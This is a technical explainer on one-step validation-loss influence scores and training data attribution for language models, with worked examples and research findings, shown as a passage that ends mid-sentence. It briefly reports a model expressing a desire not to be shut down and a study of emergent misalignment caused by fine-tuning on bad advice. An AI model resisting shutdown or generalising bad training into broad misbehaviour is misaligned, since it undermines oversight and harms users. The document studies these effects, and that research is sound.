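# How well validation-loss influence scores track what a single training example does for a language model

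## Training, loss and the question of what one example does

An influence score estimates how much one training example changes a language model's later performance. The score is positive if the example helps and negative if it harms. An example can be a web page, a source code file, or a question with its answer. One common way to compute the score is to take a single training step on the example and measure how much the model's error falls on a fixed set of texts. Influence scores are part of training data attribution, a field that tries to trace a model's behavior back to the texts it learned from.

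### How training works

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model does this over a very large body of text, and a training program adjusts the model to make the tokens that came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

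The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

loss at one position = −log p(correct next token, given all the tokens before it)

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". A model that put all its probability on the right word would have a loss of zero. The loss on a longer text is the average over its positions.

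What training changes is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and a training step moves every parameter a little way against it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move, and it usually varies over a run. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate rose to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and later fell to a tenth of that (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). All else equal, a document therefore moves the parameters less if it appears late in training.

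In practice, almost every training step uses a batch of documents, and the gradient is an average over the whole batch. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 4 million tokens per step. Its pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, or roughly 1,500 tokens per document, so a document of average length made up about 1/2,600 of its batch. A full pass over the mix takes nearly 1.5 million steps.

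The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above unchanged, using the gradient of a randomly drawn batch. AdamW, introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. It separately shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The difference matters for influence scores because, under AdamW, the change that a document causes depends partly on earlier batches. AdamW was the default for nearly a decade. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some recent large models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, use a newer optimizer called Muon for much of the network.

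The training program periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of program code and saved a checkpoint every 5 billion tokens, for a total of twenty. Researchers can use a checkpoint to ask what a given example would have done for the model at that point in training.

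### Loss and task results

"The loss" can mean several things, depending on which texts it is computed on. Training loss is the loss on the batches that the model is learning from. Recording it takes no extra computation, but it can be misleadingly low if the model has memorized some of those texts. Held-out loss avoids this problem by using texts from the same collection that the researchers kept out of training. Both measure how well the model predicts the texts in the collection, not how well it performs any particular task.

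Researchers compute an influence score using a validation set, a fixed set of texts on which they measure the model's loss. These texts can be ordinary held-out text or come from tasks. Xing and colleagues, for example, measured the loss on programming problems paired with reference solutions, using at most 200 problems per task. For one family of problems, they had a larger model, CodeLlama-34B, write the solutions. They left out especially complex problems, partly because even the larger model could not reliably solve every problem.

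Unlike loss, benchmark metrics count successes. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference. For programs, a common metric is pass@1, often measured on HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced. A HumanEval program counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small automatic checks of its behavior. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passes, so pass@1 allows one attempt.

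Loss can change without changing a metric such as accuracy. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the right answer of a multiple-choice question and 0.60 to a wrong one, and after some training gives them 0.40 and 0.50. The loss on the right answer has fallen substantially, from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy is unchanged.

People score single examples with loss in large part because pass@1 is insensitive to small changes in a model. HumanEval has 164 problems, so with one attempt at each, the smallest possible change in pass@1 is about 0.6 percentage points, and one training step on one file will rarely cause it. Loss registers much smaller changes and takes less compute. Xing and colleagues note that scoring a pretraining corpus by running code would mean executing billions of programs.

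### Comparing two rankings

Much of the evidence about influence scores comes from scoring the same examples twice, either at two checkpoints or with a method that needs little compute and one that needs much more, and checking whether the results agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the scores and ignores their sizes. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

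Here are five invented examples with scores at two checkpoints, in ten-thousandths of a unit of loss:

| Example | Earlier score | Earlier rank | Later score | Later rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 4 | −6 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −7 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of items. With S = 4 and n = 5, this is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The correlation is still high because the only change is that two pairs of neighbors have swapped places. If only A and E had swapped places, S would be 32 and the correlation would be −0.6.

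A high correlation is not evidence that the effects are the same size, because dividing every later score by a hundred would leave a correlation of 0.8 unchanged. The correlation also summarizes the whole list in one number, so it doesn't show where in the list the scores agree. A correlation of 0.5 over 20,000 examples could come from good agreement at the two ends and almost none in the middle, or from mediocre agreement everywhere.

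### Why anyone wants the effect of a single example

One reason to estimate what a single training example does is to explain a model's behavior. In *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied a response in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. They estimated which training sequences most raised the probability of that response. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared strings of words with the response, such as "continue existing", but otherwise had little to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. If the estimates are right, the smaller model was matching phrases and the larger one was drawing on themes, a difference that would matter to somebody worried about the response.

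Influence scores can also be used to find harmful data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Fine-tuning on narrowly bad material can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI studied which of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice caused this effect. Removing a random fifth of them barely changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it by almost 10. A filter that only separates good advice from bad would have missed these differences, because all of the advice was bad.

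Developers also have to choose what to train on. They already filter and reweight their data, mostly by properties of the text such as its topic or apparent quality. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) argues that attribution could improve those choices by showing which properties of a text make it useful to a model. The paper distinguishes a document's past contribution from its future value, because text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it.

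### Why it is hard to find out

The obvious experiment is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results. Paulo and colleagues could do something close to this with whole groups of examples because their runs were short, with 5,900 examples in batches of 16, or fewer than 400 steps. They trained twelve models for each filtering experiment, varying the random starting values and the order of the data, to average out differences unrelated to the filter.

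Rerunning pretraining to test single documents would be very expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. At that rate, the main pretraining phase alone cost about $2 million. Testing a thousand documents with a separate run for each would cost about $2 billion and cover less than a millionth of the documents in the mix. The results might still be worthless, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance, and that difference may well be larger than the effect of one document among billions.

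So people estimate an example's effect instead, but the estimates are hard to check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that retraining large models to verify attributions is impractical, so the field lacks a reliable way to tell whether a new method is an improvement.

### The claim and its premises

The claim to test is that an example with a high validation-loss score improves the finished model's downstream performance. Downstream performance means the model's results on tasks people care about, such as the share of programming problems it solves.

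Two definitions have to come first. One is of the effect of an example on a finished model, for which the standard candidate is the leave-one-out effect, the change that results from repeating the training without that example. The other is of the one-step score, which *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) describes as the decrease in validation loss from a single gradient step on the example. Getting from that score to a real gain then takes five premises, and the evidence on them follows in this order:

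1. The score is accurate. An exact one-step score needs a training step and a pass over the validation set for every example, which Xing and colleagues call infeasible for large datasets. Researchers therefore often use a cheaper estimate, and the estimate has to agree with the thing it replaces.
2. The effect lasts beyond one step. Hundreds of thousands of steps may follow, and later text can overwrite what the example taught or teach the same thing anyway.
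3. The score holds at other checkpoints. An example that helps a half-trained model has to help a more advanced one too, if a developer means to use the score later in the run.
4. The scores add up over sets. Ten thousand examples with high scores may all have them for the same reason, in which case most of the ten thousand are redundant.
5. Lower validation loss means better task results.

Not everybody needs all five premises. Someone tracing the source of one strange answer can do without the premise about task results, because they are interested in the probability of that answer itself. Someone filtering a corpus can hardly avoid assuming additivity, because developers never add or remove just one document.

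## What the effect of one example can mean

The accuracy of an influence score depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. The usual choice is the leave-one-out effect, but researchers use at least four others, and these can differ widely for the same training example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes the need to separate the target from the approximation as a major lesson of recent work. Some of the best-known failures of influence scores came from comparing an estimate of one quantity with a measurement of another.

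Suppose a web page gives the year a village bridge opened, and that fact appears nowhere else in the training corpus. The validation text is a sentence that states the same fact in other words, and L is the model's loss on that sentence.

### Five quantities

The immediate effect compares the model just before the training step on the page with the model just after it:

immediate effect = L(before the step) − L(after the step)

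This is probably large for the bridge page. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an ancestor of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. In some runs each passage appeared only once. The probability of the invented facts jumped as soon as the model trained on the passage, then fell again as training on ordinary text continued. The jump took several steps to peak because AdamW uses a running average of gradients, so a measurement after exactly one step can miss part of even the immediate effect.

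The leave-one-out effect compares two complete trainings:

leave-one-out effect = L(trained without the page) − L(trained with the page)

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces the idea of removing an example to measure its effect to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote of "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982. An effect measured this way depends on everything that happens in training after the model sees the example, including forgetting. When Chang and colleagues showed a model a passage ten times and then stopped, the remaining share of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of further steps, so about as much was lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. They infer that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are too far apart. If so, a single example seen early in a long run may have almost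 no effect by the end, even if its immediate effect was large.

The effect of an example also depends on how it is measured. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned facts one after another and completely stopped giving some of them in their answers. When the training consisted of repeated statements, the models still kept about 69% of the log-probability that these forgotten facts had originally gained. The training therefore still had a large effect on loss, but none on whether the models could answer questions about these facts.

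The leave-one-out effect also takes no account of where in the run the page appeared. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, formalized an alternative that does, building on a 2019 definition by Hara and colleagues. The experimenter drops the page from the one batch that contained it and replays the rest of the run with the same batches in the same order:

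trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect = L(end of the replay) − L(end of the original run)

This effect may be close to the immediate one if the bridge page came in the last hundred steps, because the model has had little time to forget it, but it may be near zero if the page came halfway through training. The effect also depends on what the later text contains. In Wang and colleagues' example, an early document about quantum computing loses influence on the final model if many similar documents follow it.

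A random seed is a number that fixes a run's chance choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data. The average effect is the mean of the leave-one-out effect over many seeds:

average effect = mean over seeds of [L(trained without the page) − L(trained with the page)]

For the bridge page, this average mixes a few runs in which the page came late with many in which the model had time to forget it. Developers choosing data for a future run want the average, because they don't yet know where the page will fall. Someone explaining why one existing model knows the year wants the trajectory-specific effect. *MAGIC* (2025) makes a similar distinction and argues for studying single models, because differences between seeds can't be attributed to data.

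The fifth quantity, the proximal Bregman response, starts from the finished model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, define it through a further round of training that minimizes

(average change in predictions on the training data) − (1/N) × (loss on the page) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the finished parameters)

Here N is the number of training examples, and λ sets how strongly the training penalizes changes to the parameters. The Bregman divergence measures the change in predictions. Because of the minus sign, this training pushes up the loss on the page, with the same weight the page had in the original average, while limiting other changes to the model. The effect is the resulting rise in L.

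Under that definition, the bridge page has the same value for a given finished model whether the model saw it in the first batch or the last. The value can be substantial even if the model has forgotten the year, because making the page less probable tends to make the other sentence less probable too.

### Where retraining and estimates part ways

For some simple models these distinctions hardly matter. A strictly convex loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and training that runs to completion arrives there whatever the seed or the order of the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used this property to test influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how far the lowest point moves when one example loses a little weight. They trained a logistic regression, a simple convex classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten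 digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, they removed that image alone and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

They also reported a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network, whose loss is not convex. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and after removing an image, they continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting over. The result therefore provides little evidence about retraining from scratch.

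When other researchers did start over, the match was often poor. Bae and colleagues explained this by dividing the discrepancy into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished model. A deep network's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts.
- The proximity gap comes from a damping term that keeps the calculation stable. It acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
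- The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop before the loss reaches a minimum. More training then changes the model even if no example is missing.
- Linearization error comes from treating the model's response to a removal as a straight line.
- Solver error comes from approximating a matrix calculation that is too large to do exactly.

Only the linearization and solver errors are mistakes in the estimate, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the gaps. The gaps are differences between the leave-one-out effect and the quantity that influence functions approximate, which is the proximal Bregman response. In a small language model with two layers, the non-convergence gap contributed most. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues found these Spearman correlations between influence estimates and measured changes in test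 loss:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued from finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation rests on the removal of only twenty images, so the small correlations are imprecise. The contrast between the first and last columns is too large and too regular to be explained by this imprecision, but part of the improvement comes from choosing a target that suits the method. Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples, which seems right. The response is a weaker guide to whether a page is worth including in the next run, because that depends on what happens when a model trains with the page from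 the beginning.

Even when an example's effect is measured by continuing training from a checkpoint, influence scores track it less well if the training goes on for long. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, took a checkpoint, slightly lowered the weight of one training example, and continued training. A comparison run used the same batches and random choices. They repeated this for 32 training examples and compared the differences in loss on 16 test examples with influence scores from the original checkpoint. For BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentences, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and stayed around zero. For an image network, it started lower and declined steadily.

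What they call the fading of influence is a decline in the forecast's accuracy. The models moved further apart. In a related test, Schioppa and colleagues gave sixteen examples extra weight, and the distance between the two sets of parameters grew exponentially with the accumulated learning rate. Dropping one page early in a long run might therefore change the final model quite a lot, in ways that have little to do with the page's content.

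### One effect or a distribution

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) drew the more radical conclusion that an example has influence only relative to a state of the model. The change in loss from a step on the bridge page depends on both the page and the parameters at that moment, and different seeds take a model through different parameters. To test how much this matters, they trained small classifiers on roughly 1,000 handwritten characters, measured leave-one-out effects by retraining, and repeated the process from other starting parameters. The effects from different starting parameters had an average Spearman correlation of 0.04 for digits and 0.004 for letters. When only the order of the data changed, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.005. To address this, they averaged influence scores over many model states.

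Correlations this low could mean that examples have different effects in different runs, or that their effects are stable but tiny compared with chance variation. Suppose every effect is stable, but the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation ten times that of the true effects. Two independent sets of measurements would then correlate at about 1/(1 + 10²), or 0.01, which is within the range that K and Søgaard found. So their result can't rule out stable effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, favor the second explanation, writing that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy".

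They propose treating the effect of an example as a shift in a distribution. Training on the same data with different seeds gives a range of models, each with its own L, and training without the example gives another range. Comparing the means of the two distributions gives the average effect described above. One can also compare their variances, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

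These comparisons can pick out different examples. In a toy regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Removing the bridge page could plausibly reduce that variation instead. No run would learn the year without the page, and only the few runs that train on it late would learn the year with it, so removing it would change those few models a lot but barely move the average.

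### How many runs it takes

Noise can hide the effect of an example even when the dataset is tiny. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained a small network on 150 images of digits, using ten seeds. For each combination of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the leave-one-out effect differed from zero. The average p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect, was 0.33. With 500 small photographs, it was 0.69. Only a few combinations showed a clear effect. Much of the noise came from the starting parameters. When only the batches varied, the average p-value for the digits fell to 0.025.

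Large groups of examples are easier to study. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random subsets of a dataset and divided the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets. The ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, but only 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset. In the two language tasks, the choice of subset mattered more than the random seed. But two random subsets usually differ in many examples, not just one like the bridge page.

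Suppose that L has a standard deviation of σ between seeds and that the average effect of the page is 0.1σ. A pair of runs, one with the page and one without, gives one measurement of the effect. If the seeds are independent, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, about fourteen times the effect, and a single pair would get the sign right only about 53% of the time. With n pairs, the standard error of the average falls to σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

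0.1σ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8/0.1)² ≈ 1,570

That is more than 3,100 complete trainings for one page. At roughly $2 million each, as for the larger Olmo 3 model, they would cost over $6 billion. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect of 0.01σ would take about 157,000 pairs.

Using the same seed for both runs in a pair can reduce the number of pairs needed. If their results have a correlation of ρ, the number falls to about 1,570 × (1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 would leave 157. But long runs may not stay that closely correlated. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that, with a fixed batch size, removing one document can change the step at which later documents appear. They add that chaotic training dynamics can send the two runs to very different parameters even with all the randomness fixed. An exact replay that keeps every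 other document in its original batch avoids the shift in steps and needs only one extra run. It measures the trajectory-specific effect without seed noise, but only for that seed and data order.

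## The one-step validation-loss score

The immediate effect is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because it takes one training step and no retraining. A one-step score is the immediate effect of a step on a single example, starting from a saved checkpoint:

I(x) = L(V | M) − L(V | M after one step on x)

Here M is the model at the checkpoint, x is the example, V is the validation set, and L is the average loss. A score of 0.001 means the step lowered the average loss by 0.001, which is like raising the model's typical probability for the correct token by about 0.1%. The model doesn't need to have seen the example, so developers can score text they are considering using.

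The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the checkpoint and measure its loss on the validation set. One measurement serves for all the examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the example.
3. Use that gradient to take one training step.
4. Measure the validation loss again and subtract it from the first measurement.
5. Restore the original parameters and go on to the next example.

Without the last step, each score would depend on the examples that came before it.

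Xing and colleagues call the result a DIScore. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) introduce *MATES*, a method for choosing pretraining data while a model trains. They call the score the "oracle" data influence to distinguish it from a smaller model's estimates. The word "oracle" can mislead, because the score is exact only for the effect of one step.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has just two parameters, a and b, and its validation loss is (a² + 4b²)/2. At a checkpoint where both parameters equal 1, the loss is 2.5 and its gradient is (1, 4). Here are three training examples, scored with plain gradient steps:

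| Learning rate | Example's gradient | New (a, b) | New loss | One-step score | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 2.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | (0, −1) | (1, 1.1) | 2.92 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| 0.6 | (0, 4) | (1, −1.4) | 4.42 | −1.92 | 9.60 |

The first-order estimate assumes the validation loss has a constant slope. It multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the two gradients, which for the first example is 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 4 × 0) = 0.20. The true score is slightly lower because the slope decreases as *a* approaches zero.

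The third estimate has the wrong sign. The step moves b toward zero but overshoots, so b ends up further from zero than it began. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same example would score 1.28. Its score is negative at any rate above 0.5. So whether an example helps can depend on the size of the step as well as on the text.

Jing, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility*, use the same score to filter synthetic solutions to math problems. They show that the first-order estimate can be wrong by at most

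(β/2) × (learning rate)² × (length of the example's gradient)²

where β is the greatest curvature of the validation loss, or 4 in this example. For the third row the bound is 11.52, which is exactly the gap between 9.60 and −1.92. Doubling the learning rate doubles the estimate but quadruples the bound, so the estimate is most reliable for small steps.

### From influence functions to a single step

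Yu and colleagues derive the one-step score from the influence functions that Koh and Liang tested. They start with a model whose parameters θ minimize the average loss on n training examples. Giving one example x a small extra weight ε moves the minimum, and the influence of x is the rate at which the validation loss changes with ε.

At a minimum, the gradient of the weighted training loss is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

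H × dθ/dε + g(x) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by the validation gradient g(V) gives the classical formula:

influence of x = −g(V) · H⁻¹ g(x)

This part of the derivation assumes that training has converged, so the gradient is zero, and that H is positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upward in every direction. Neither assumption is safe for a language model in the middle of pretraining.

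The next move is to set ε to 1/n, roughly the weight that x would have as one more training example. The influence is then approximately

n × [L(V | new minimum) − L(V | old minimum)]

This compares two fully trained models, although it already looks like a one-step score. To apply it to a partly trained model, Yu and colleagues add a damping term, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is large enough to make the sum positive definite. They then replace the old minimum with the current model and the new minimum with the model after one step.

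Damping ensures that the matrix has an inverse, but it doesn't show that a single step leads to the new minimum. A plain gradient step changes the parameters by −η g(x), where η is the learning rate, while the damped formula gives a change of −(1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹ g(x). The two changes point in the same direction for every example only if the curvature described by H is equal in all directions or λ is so large that the curvature hardly matters.

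The difference can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose the training loss in the two-parameter example has the same curvature as the validation loss but has its minimum at (1, 1), so the model has converged. Example P has gradient (2, 0) and example Q has gradient (0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the one-step score is 0.18 for P and 0.38 for Q. The classical formula, with its sign flipped so that helpful examples are positive, gives 2 for P and 1 for Q, because it divides each parameter's contribution by the curvature. With damping λ, these values become 2/(1 + λ) and 4/(4 + λ), so Q ranks higher only when λ is above 2.

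The derivation is therefore better as a motivation for the score than as a proof. Its two assumptions matter when someone uses the score to estimate what retraining would do, but not when they use it to measure what one step does.

The derivation also explains why signs differ between papers. The classical formula gives the change in loss, so a negative number means that the example helps. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign at the end. Jing and colleagues define positive scores as helpful, but their chart puts the best examples on the left, among the negative values. Anyone using published scores should check the sign, for example by scoring a copy of a validation text. If positive means helpful and the step is small, the copy should get a positive score. Here, as before, positive means helpful.

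### Scores for 20,000 code samples

The study by Xing and colleagues shows these scores in practice. They trained a code model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch so that earlier training could not confound the results. They drew its 100 billion training tokens at random from the 260 billion in StarCoderData, a public collection. Training took 560 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s.

The learning rate stayed at 10⁻⁴ for most of the run. A one-step score is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so if the rate had fallen tenfold between two of the twenty checkpoints, the scores would have shrunk about tenfold too, even if the examples were just as useful.

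Xing and colleagues drew the samples to score from the 160 billion tokens that the model had not seen. They took 2,000 from each of ten programming languages, seven common ones and three rare ones such as AppleScript. They scored every sample on seven tasks: HumanEval in Python, Java and C++, three other sets of Python problems, and Bird-SQL, which tests database queries.

At the final checkpoint, the scores averaged over tasks roughly followed a bell curve centered near zero. For the four tasks with detailed figures, the standard deviation within a language ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0024. The table compares samples in the language of the task with the other nine languages, in units of 0.0001:

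| Task | Same language: mean | Other languages: range of means | Same language: standard deviation | Other languages: range of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | −2.8 | −1.7 to 0.3 | 10.4 | 4.1 to 7.7 |
| HumanEval, C++ | −2.6 | −1.3 to 0.1 | 10.1 | 3.6 to 7.2 |
| Bird-SQL | −3.1 | −1.8 to 0.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 to 13.9 |
| DS-1000, Python | −2.5 | −3.9 to −1.4 | 22.8 | 10.9 to 16.2 |

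On average, Python files were not the best training data for Python problems. In three of the four tasks, samples in the language of the task had the lowest mean score of all ten languages. But their scores were also the most spread out, with more samples that helped a lot and more that hurt a lot. Xing and colleagues conclude that simply adding more data in the right language is inefficient, and that filtering matters most for that data. The wider spread is probably to be expected, since a step on Python code changes many of the parameters that the model uses for Python problems, for better or worse.

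Across the four tasks and ten languages, 35 of the 40 mean scores are negative. Xing and colleagues describe the means as close to zero, which is true relative to the spread. But with 2,000 samples per language, even a small mean can be clearly different from zero. For Python samples scored on the Python version of HumanEval, the standard error is about 0.00002, and the mean is about twelve standard errors below zero. If those scores are normally distributed, about 39% of the Python samples helped.

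The model's validation loss improved substantially over a run on randomly chosen code from the same collection, so this result probably doesn't mean that typical code harms the model. One possible explanation for the negative scores is overshooting, because a step on one example follows a much noisier gradient than a step on a whole batch. In the two-parameter model, examples with gradients (0, 9) and (0, −7) score 1.98 and −3.78 at a learning rate of 0.1, for an average of −0.90. A single step on their average gradient, (0, 1), lowers the loss by 0.38. A useful example may therefore get a slightly negative score, so zero is not a natural boundary between good and bad data.

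The choice of validation set also affects how many scores are positive. When Yu and colleagues scored web text for a model with 410 million parameters, the share of positive scores was more than 20% higher with LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, than with the other sets they tried. One set of science questions gave more positive scores when the model had to predict the answer in words than when it had to choose a letter.

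### What a score near zero can tell us

A score near zero shows that one step on the example barely changed the average validation loss at that checkpoint. There are several possible reasons:

- The model already predicts the example well, so the gradient is tiny.
- The gradient is large, but it mostly changes parameters that don't affect the validation texts.
- The step helps with some validation texts and hurts with others. An average over tasks can hide large effects in the same way.
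- The step goes in a useful direction, but overshooting cancels the gain.

The model has little left to learn from an example of the first kind, but it may learn a lot from one of the second kind about something the validation set doesn't test. The score alone can't distinguish the two, but comparing the example's own loss before and after the step would help.

The sign of a small score is also unreliable. If the change in loss varies between validation problems with a standard deviation of 0.005, the average change over the 164 problems in HumanEval has a standard error of about 0.0004, which is as large as many of the scores that Xing and colleagues measured. A different selection of similar problems could easily make a score of 0.0002 negative. Xing and colleagues describe the effect of samples with scores near zero as "somewhat random". Such samples may still be useful, especially in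 large numbers, because a benefit too small to detect in one step can build up over many.

### What the probe leaves out

In real training, each step uses an example together with hundreds or thousands of others. *OPUS* (2026), a method that selects data at every training step, therefore defines an example's value as the extra reduction in validation loss from adding it to the examples already chosen for the batch. In the two-parameter model, the example with gradient (2, 0) lowers the loss by 0.18 on its own. If the rest of the batch has already moved a from 1 to 0.2, the same example lowers the loss by only 0.02.

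Yu and colleagues tested whether batch size matters by taking steps on 80,000 batches of 16 examples and using a regression to estimate each example's contribution. They report that the results were not sensitive to batch size if the scores came from the same checkpoint. This is some evidence that batch size has little influence on an example's average effect across random batches. But the regression assumes that contributions add up, so the test provides little evidence about an example batched with near-copies of itself.

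The optimizer's saved state also affects the score, because AdamW scales down its updates to parameters with large recent gradients. For a training example with gradient (3, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, a plain gradient step gives a score of about −0.17. If recent gradients were typically of size 1 for parameter a and 4 for parameter b, AdamW shrinks the harmful change to b, and the score becomes 0.15, ignoring AdamW's averaging of recent gradients. If AdamW starts with no history, its first step moves every parameter by the same amount, and the score is −0.33. Xing and colleagues do not specify whether their probe kept the saved state.

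AdamW usually gives the newest gradient a weight of only one tenth in its running average, so much of the step can come from earlier batches, and that part is nearly the same for every example. If the score includes this average, a similar amount is added to every example's score, which has little effect on the ranking but can change the sign of many scores.

*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) compared scores based on five optimizers. Each score measures how well the example's gradient, after the optimizer transforms it, matches the validation gradient, then subtracts a penalty for overlap with the rest of the batch. Lion keeps only the sign of each parameter's update, and its running average of past gradients can determine nearly all the signs, so different examples get almost the same score. For models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, scores based on AdamW's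 rescaling worked best for selecting data even when Muon did the training, so the score that most closely imitates the real update isn't necessarily the most useful one.

The probe also stops after one step, so its score would be just as high for a fact that the model forgets a thousand steps later as for one that it keeps. Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLISS* that scores from a fixed model or a short update do not easily capture how the value of data changes during pretraining.

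### The cost, and a way to reverse the test

Direct scoring time grows in proportion to both the number of examples and the size of the validation set. Yu and colleagues used 1,024 validation texts and needed about 2.5 seconds per score on one processor for a model with 1 billion parameters. Collecting 160,000 scores took about 14 hours on eight processors. Training the model took four days.

That run used 25.6 million sequences. Scoring all of them would have taken about 93 days on the same machine, more than twenty times as long as training, and the scores would have applied to only one checkpoint. So Yu and colleagues scored a small sample and trained another model to predict the other scores.

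Scoring is more practical for fine-tuning. Jing and colleagues scored about 351,000 math problems in 4.4 hours on sixteen H100 processors, or 0.7 seconds of processor time per problem. Their model was small, with about 1 billion parameters, and they used only 100 validation problems.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* avoids the repeated validation passes by reversing the roles of the two datasets. The first-order estimate of a one-step score is

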